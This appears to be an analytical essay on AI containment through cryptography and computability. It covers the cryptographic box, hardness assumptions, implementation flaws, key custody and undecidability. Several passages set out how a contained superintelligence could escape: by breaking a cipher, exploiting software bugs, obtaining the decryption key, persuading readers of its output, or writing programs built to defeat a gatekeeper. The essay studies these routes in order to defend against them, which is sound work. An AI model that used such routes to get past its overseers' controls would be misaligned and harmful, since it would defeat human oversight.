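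Schneier points out in *Lattice-Based Cryptosystems and Quantum Cryptanalysis* that the decades of failed attacks on lattices used ordinary computers, and that researchers have done far less work on quantum attacks. Such attacks are a concern because lattices repeat at regular intervals, and Shor's algorithm breaks RSA by exploiting a hidden repetition.

Obfuscation ranks low because its security requires several assumptions to hold at once. Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed in 2022 how to build it from three assumptions, one of them about a special kind of elliptic curve. If each had an independent 5% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails would be 1 − 0.95^3, or about 14%. A large quantum computer would break the elliptic-curve assumption and therefore the scheme.

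### Safety margins

*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) recommends choosing key sizes that can withstand the improvements in attacks that AI will bring. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells homomorphic encryption, so she has an interest in the field's reputation, but the advice is standard. How well it works depends on how the attacks improve.

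Suppose that the best attack on an n-bit key takes 2^n steps, and that n = 256.

- If a new attack takes 2^(n/2) steps, security falls to 128 bits. Doubling the key length restores it. Grover's quantum search algorithm has this effect on symmetric ciphers.
- If a new attack takes n^3 steps, security falls to 24 bits. Doubling the key length adds only three more, and reaching 128 bits would take a key of about seven trillion bits, or 870 gigabytes.

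A security margin protects against gradual progress in attacks but does almost nothing against a polynomial-time method. Both have weakened public-key systems. Attacks on symmetric ciphers have mostly improved gradually, and a larger margin for these ciphers takes little extra computation. Schneier imagines a version of AES with 512-bit keys and blocks and 128 rounds, which he thinks would be secure unless mathematics is fundamentally different from what people now understand. It would do about 13 times as many rounds as AES-128. This delay might be a problem for a bank, but it would be acceptable in a chip that checks one token an hour.

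### Combined schemes

A designer can also combine two systems so that an attacker must break both. To encrypt a bit m, the designer chooses a random bit a, computes b = m + a (mod 2), and encrypts a with one system and b with the other. Either bit alone is random, so an attacker who breaks only one system learns nothing about m. Similarly, a device can require valid signatures from two different systems.

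CIRG encourages such combinations if their parts rest on different mathematical foundations. It also advises users of the new standards to choose the highest security level they can, and asks NIST to standardise more kinds of public-key system, even less efficient ones. Martin reports that websites typically pair ML-KEM with an older algorithm, which protects the data from today's computers if ML-KEM fails. The older algorithm is usually a 256-bit elliptic curve. If that curve is as weak as the rumours suggest, the pair may be hardly safer than ML-KEM alone.

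The benefit of combining hardness assumptions depends on whether they fail together. If two assumptions each have a 5% chance of failing, and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. But if 4 of those 5 percentage points come from a single discovery that would break both, the chance is at least 4%, or at least 16 times as high. If the same discovery would also break a third assumption, the chance that all three fail is still at least 4%.

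A single advance can break several assumptions at once. Shor's algorithm breaks both factoring and elliptic curves, so combining those two gives no protection against a quantum computer. A better method for finding short vectors could weaken both kinds of lattice assumption. A practical algorithm for NP-complete problems would break everything below the first row of the ranking, except possibly quantum sampling.

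Two systems that rest on unrelated hardness assumptions can still fail together, because the same superintelligence may be able to break both. Suppose an AI has a 10% chance of becoming very good at finding algorithms. If it does, it has a 50% chance of breaking each system, independently; otherwise it breaks neither. Each system then fails 5% of the time, but both fail 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 2.5%, of the time, which is ten times the rate if their failures were independent overall. Using unrelated assumptions reduces the risk that a single theorem breaks both systems, but not the risk that a single AI finds a separate way to break each.

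The strongest combination pairs a safeguard that relies on a hardness assumption with one that does not. A shutdown system could require both a hash-based signature and the next token from a stored list of random numbers. An AI that learnt to forge the signature would still have to guess or steal the token.

Combining schemes is much harder for the cryptographic box. Nearly all known fully homomorphic schemes rely on lattices, so there are few schemes of other kinds to pair them with. Running one scheme inside another would also multiply their slowdowns. If each layer slowed a program by a factor of 10,000, two layers would slow it by 10^8, and a language model that normally reads a short prompt in 5 milliseconds would take nearly six days.

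### Why containment needs a stricter standard

Goldwasser thinks confidence should come from systems that withstand scrutiny and "evolve in response to new discoveries". NIST (2026) too wants cryptographers to re-evaluate their projections as AI improves, although it remains confident in its post-quantum standards after assessing Anthropic's lattice results. Commerce can work this way because a bank whose cipher fails can replace it, reimburse its customers and continue. Researchers published the first serious attack on SHA-1 in 2005, twelve years before anyone produced a collision, so most users had time to switch.

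Replacing cryptographic algorithms is slow. AI Frontiers cites a NIST estimate that new algorithms take 10 to 20 years to come into general use. Hurst notes that military and intelligence equipment may have to run for decades, and wants designers to let operators change algorithms again without an outage.

Operators of a containment scheme may never get the chance to replace a broken cipher. If a superintelligence breaks the cipher and escapes, installing a better one will not bring it back, and the superintelligence might prevent the installation. Human cryptographers usually publish the theoretical weaknesses they find, but a hostile AI would not, so operators would also get no warning.

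Small risks also add up when nobody can undo a failure. If a scheme has a 1% chance of failing each year, it has about a 26% chance of failing within 30 years (1 − 0.99^30). Operators can reduce this risk by relying on the assumption for less time. If they run a boxed AI for a week and then destroy every encrypted copy, an attack that somebody discovers a year later does no harm.

By this standard, only the top two rows of the ranking are acceptable as a sole barrier. Symmetric ciphers and hashes are acceptable only with a large margin. Unstructured lattices are reasonable as part of a combination. Structured lattices, codes, factoring and elliptic curves are good enough for commerce, but a superintelligence might need only one new idea to defeat them. Obfuscation and quantum sampling are research topics.

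Better evidence could change this order. CIRG asks AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each, so that failed attacks also count as evidence. The trend is partly in the other direction. Schneier cites a report that OpenAI has told its researchers to stop such work. He expects this to help for only a few months, until openly available models catch up.

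## If the assumption holds, is the AI contained?

A true hardness assumption does not contain an AI by itself, because containment has to limit what happens in the world and a cryptographic proof limits only what an observer can learn. If the lattice problems behind homomorphic encryption are intractable, no superintelligence will ever break the cipher. A correctly built cryptographic box, which runs an AI entirely under encryption, would then keep the AI from affecting anything until somebody decrypted its output and acted on it.

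### What a security proof promises

The standard definition of secure encryption compares two messages of the same length, m0 and m1. Let D be any feasible test that receives a ciphertext but not the secret key, and outputs 0 or 1. The encryption is secure if every such test satisfies

|Pr[D(Enc(m0)) = 1] − Pr[D(Enc(m1)) = 1]| ≤ ε,

where ε is negligibly small. For the box, let m0 be the AI's code and m1 a harmless program of the same length. The test runs whichever program it receives, still encrypted, and outputs 1 if a certain harm follows. As long as nobody uses the key,

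Pr[harm with the AI] ≤ Pr[harm with the harmless program] + ε.

This is a real containment guarantee. It covers every program of that length and every harm that a feasible test could recognise, including harms nobody has thought of.

The inequality no longer applies once the keyholder decrypts an answer s and releases it, because the outside world then has information that came through the key. A weaker bound replaces it. The AI can now affect the world only through its choice of s, so

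Pr[harm] ≤ (the chance of harm from the most dangerous s that could come out) + ε.

Better encryption cannot reduce the first term. Suppose the operators ask for a new drug and decrypt a chemical formula. The proof shows that the AI sent out only the formula, but not that the drug is safe.

### Usefulness against secrecy

The more the operators let out, the more answers they have to consider.

| Output | Possible outputs |
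|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 |
| One yes-or-no answer | 2 |
| 20 yes-or-no answers | about a million |
| A page of 2,000 characters, at 8 bits each | 2^16,000 |

People can think through the consequences of both answers to a yes-or-no question, but not of every page an AI could write. An automatic check reduces the number of outputs the AI can choose from. If only 1,000 designs would pass the check, the AI has about 10 bits of choice, however long each design is.

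*On Controllability of AI* quotes the philosopher David Chalmers's remark that a truly leakproof system is "impossible, or at least pointless". A secure cipher would make the box nearly leakproof, but if nobody opens it, it is still pointless for anyone who wants an answer. Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues describe the same trade-off in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*. Complete isolation gives up the AI's benefits, and any communication carries some risk. They cite Roman Yampolskiy's suggestion of allowing only yes-or-no answers, and his view that nobody should ever let such an AI out of its box.

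### What the proof leaves out

Both bounds assume that the real system behaves like the mathematical one. Ordinary cryptographic software often does not, even when the cipher is sound.

Blessing, Specter and Weitzner (2021), in *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto*, studied vulnerabilities in eight widely used cryptographic libraries, the shared code that other programs use for encryption. The median vulnerability was open to attack for 4.18 years. Only 27.2% of the vulnerabilities were cryptographic, while 37.2% were errors in how the software handled memory. The best-known memory error is Heartbleed, a missing check in the library OpenSSL that let attackers read servers' private memory. Up to 66% of websites were vulnerable when the flaw became public in 2014.

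Even a sound cryptographic library does not protect a system if programmers misuse it. Blessing and colleagues cite an earlier study of 269 cryptographic vulnerabilities, of which only 17% came from the libraries' own code and most came from programs that used a library incorrectly.

The amount of code matters too. OpenSSL's programmers introduced at least one vulnerability for every thousand lines they added. At that rate, 50,000 lines of containment software would have about 50 vulnerabilities. The 300-line proof checker in Tegmark and Omohundro's plan would have 0.3 on average, and about a 74% chance of having none. These estimates are rough, since careful programmers can do better and can prove some small programs correct. Still, they are a good reason to keep the trusted part of a system small.

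AI has become good at finding such flaws. According to Schneier on Security's *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (2026), an AI system from the company AISLE found all twelve previously unknown flaws that OpenSSL announced on 27 January 2026. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview found implementation errors in several major cryptographic libraries before it found the mathematical weakness in HAWK. zkSecurity, which is building an AI auditor, describes seven bugs in open-source cryptography, all now fixed.

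These searches help defenders, but they have not found every flaw. *High-Severity Vulnerabilities Patched in OpenSSL, WolfSSL* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the developers of those two libraries each fixed about a dozen more in September. A contained superintelligence might find a flaw that every earlier search had missed.

Physical leakage is another gap, and it defeated the one-time pads of the 131-B2 cipher machine. The cryptographic box is better protected against this than most systems. The machine that runs the AI handles only ciphertext, so its heat and radio waves can reveal nothing else, but the machine that holds the key lacks this protection.

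Even experts have trouble keeping decryption keys safe. Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (2025) reports that the International Association for Cryptologic Research had to cancel the result of its own election. Three trustees each held part of the key, and decryption required all three parts, so that no two trustees could read the votes on their own. When one trustee lost his part, the votes stayed secret, but nobody could count them. For the repeat election, the association decided to require only two of the three parts.

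That change makes the votes easier to recover but also easier to steal. Suppose each trustee independently has a 2% chance of losing a part and a 2% chance of giving it to a thief.

| Parts needed | Chance that the result is lost | Chance that a thief can decrypt |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 5.9% | 0.0008% |
| Any two | 0.12% | 0.12% |

If the key to a boxed AI is lost, the AI stays in the box, which is the safer failure. But operators who want its answers will be tempted to make decryption easier, as the association did. The independence assumption is also too optimistic if one AI can influence all the trustees.

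The last gap is the people who read the output, since a cipher cannot stop them from believing a harmful answer. Automatic screening cannot always close this gap. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved that, under hardness assumptions like those used in cryptography, a defender cannot build an efficient filter for some models' harmful prompts or outputs.

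A perfect cipher might add little protection beyond a strong one. Suppose, using made-up figures, that in one year an AI has a 0.1% chance of breaking the cipher, a 2% chance of exploiting a software flaw, a 1% chance of getting the key and a 5% chance of persuading a reader to do something harmful. If these are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 7.9%. Proving the cipher unbreakable would reduce it to 7.8%. The cipher is still necessary, because without it the AI would not need any of these routes, but once it is strong, work on the other three risks would help more.

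### The argument that containment is undecidable

Alfonseca and colleagues instead use theory to argue that total containment is impossible. Their proof is a reduction from the halting problem. A program that runs an arbitrary program T in isolation and then harms people is harmful if and only if T halts. A procedure that could always predict harm would therefore solve the halting problem, which no procedure can do.

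Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence can run any program a general-purpose computer can run, that its input can include any such program, and that it can perform at least one harmful action. They conclude that no single algorithm can contain it in every case.

This conclusion depends on the definition of containment, which requires a control strategy to block every harmful action and allow every harmless one. A strategy that blocks everything meets only the first requirement. The theorem rules out a strategy that always meets both, but it does not rule out one whose only mistakes are blocking harmless actions.

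The theorem also does not conflict with the cryptographic box. The box blocks every effect of every program until somebody decrypts the output, so nobody needs to predict what the AI will do. Undecidability matters when the operators want a general test for which outputs are safe to release.

The paper also cites Rice's theorem, which concerns what programs compute, but interprets it too broadly, as meaning that no procedure can decide any property that some programs have and others lack. Whether a program's text contains a certain command is such a property, and any computer can check it. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, finds that the theorem cannot in general be used to determine whether a machine has a trait such as being contained or moral, so deciding such traits is not necessarily impossible. This objection does not affect the main proof, which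 relies directly on the halting problem.

### Proofs about particular programs

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) the month after the paper appeared. It accepts the theorem but points out that engineers study particular programs, not arbitrary ones. Pythagoras's theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement. Likewise, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is entirely predictable, and researchers have formally verified an operating system.

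Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated part of this reply, arguing that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs, while a superintelligence must be able to run any program. CSER answers that engineers could design an AI not to run arbitrary subroutines, and that even a very capable AI would not need to run them. A person with pencil and paper can also carry out any program in principle, but people have reasons for choosing the calculations they do.

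CSER is right about the logic, but one of the paper's examples is now out of date. A busy beaver is a very simple program that runs for as long as its small number of states allows before halting. In 1990 a specialist predicted that nobody would ever prove the value of the longest run for five states. It was still unknown in 2021, when about 40 programs remained unsettled. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) proves that the value is 47,176,870 steps. The computer-checked proof determines whether each of 181,385,789 programs halts. General methods handled all but 13, which needed individual proofs.

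However, it can be difficult or impossible to prove whether a given program halts. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 25-state program that halts only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. The conjecture, open since 1742, states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Another program, with 748 states, searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of mathematics. If the axioms are consistent, the program runs for ever, but this cannot be proved from those axioms. A program can therefore be harmless even if no one can prove it, so designers who want a proof have to write the program in a way that makes one possible.

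The harder case for CSER is an AI that keeps writing new programs, as today's coding agents do. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) studies a gatekeeper that reads each program and may run it only if a machine can check the evidence for its safety. If a program breaks a rule such as "never open the safe", watching it for long enough will reveal the violation. But no set of rules for checking evidence can approve every safe program without also approving an unsafe one. A sound set of rules n bits long always leaves out some safe program of about n bits, so a longer set will still leave some out.

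A time limit makes the question decidable, because if a program may run for only T steps, the gatekeeper can simulate all of them in isolation. But Pérez-Acle proves that any checker that is always right must run for essentially the whole time limit on at least one program. Checking what a program would do in a year could therefore take about a year of computing.

Typical programs are much easier to check than the worst ones. In a test of 2.2 million random programs, about 1.6% broke the safety rule. Among the longest programs, which had 24 instructions, running each one for 8 steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones, but running each one for 128 steps missed none. When programs were designed to defeat a particular gatekeeper, only the gatekeeper that simulated them for the full time limit judged them correctly. A hostile superintelligence would write programs like these, so a gatekeeper's good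 record on ordinary software is little reassurance.

The gatekeeper can still be safe if it is allowed to refuse harmless programs. Let P be the set of all safe programs and O the set that the gatekeeper is obliged to admit. It needs a set A that it can check and that satisfies

O ⊆ A ⊆ P.

This is impossible for the rules that Pérez-Acle studies if O includes every safe program, but it is easy if O is a narrow class, such as programs that load a number and return it. Linux's eBPF verifier works this way, admitting only the extensions it can prove safe. A narrow class is less useful, however, because it excludes many safe programs. In one set of small models, a simple rule that banned the forbidden operation outright admitted 71.9% of the safe three-state models but only 47.3% of the safe five-state ones.

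Others who accept the undecidability result recommend restricting what designers build. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, propose building AI from operations that designers have already proved to be aligned with human wishes, and requiring it always to stop after finitely many steps. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) notes that hard constraints make safety problems more tractable, but reports that models that seem safe when tested separately can be unsafe in combination. So besides proving that each part has the desired property, designers need to prove that combining the parts preserves it.

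### What hardness can still protect

Cryptography is most useful for containment when it protects a narrow property that people can state exactly. Other safeguards have to cover what that property leaves out.

| Property | What a true hardness assumption provides | What other safeguards must cover |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy of a file | An AI that has only the encrypted file cannot read it | The AI might get the key, or learn the same facts elsewhere |
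| Authority of a command | A device can reject commands that lack a valid signature | The keyholder might sign a harmful command |
| Integrity of a record | Nobody can alter a log without changing its published hash | The log might have been false from the start |
| Secrecy of a computation | A boxed AI can send out only what the keyholder decrypts | People might act on a harmful answer |

Cryptographers can state and prove these properties because none of them requires a definition of harm, but broader plans do require one. *Pandora's Toolbox* describes a proposal for "guaranteed safe" AI with three parts: a model of the world, a safety specification and a formal verifier. Signatures could stop an AI from tampering with these parts, but they could not make the world model accurate or the specification complete.

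Pérez-Acle also offers a rule for people who write requirements for AI. A finite record can establish that a program did something, such as publishing a signed attestation before acting, but it cannot in general establish that the program will never do something. A finite record can also establish that a device met a requirement to receive a valid signature before each dangerous action.
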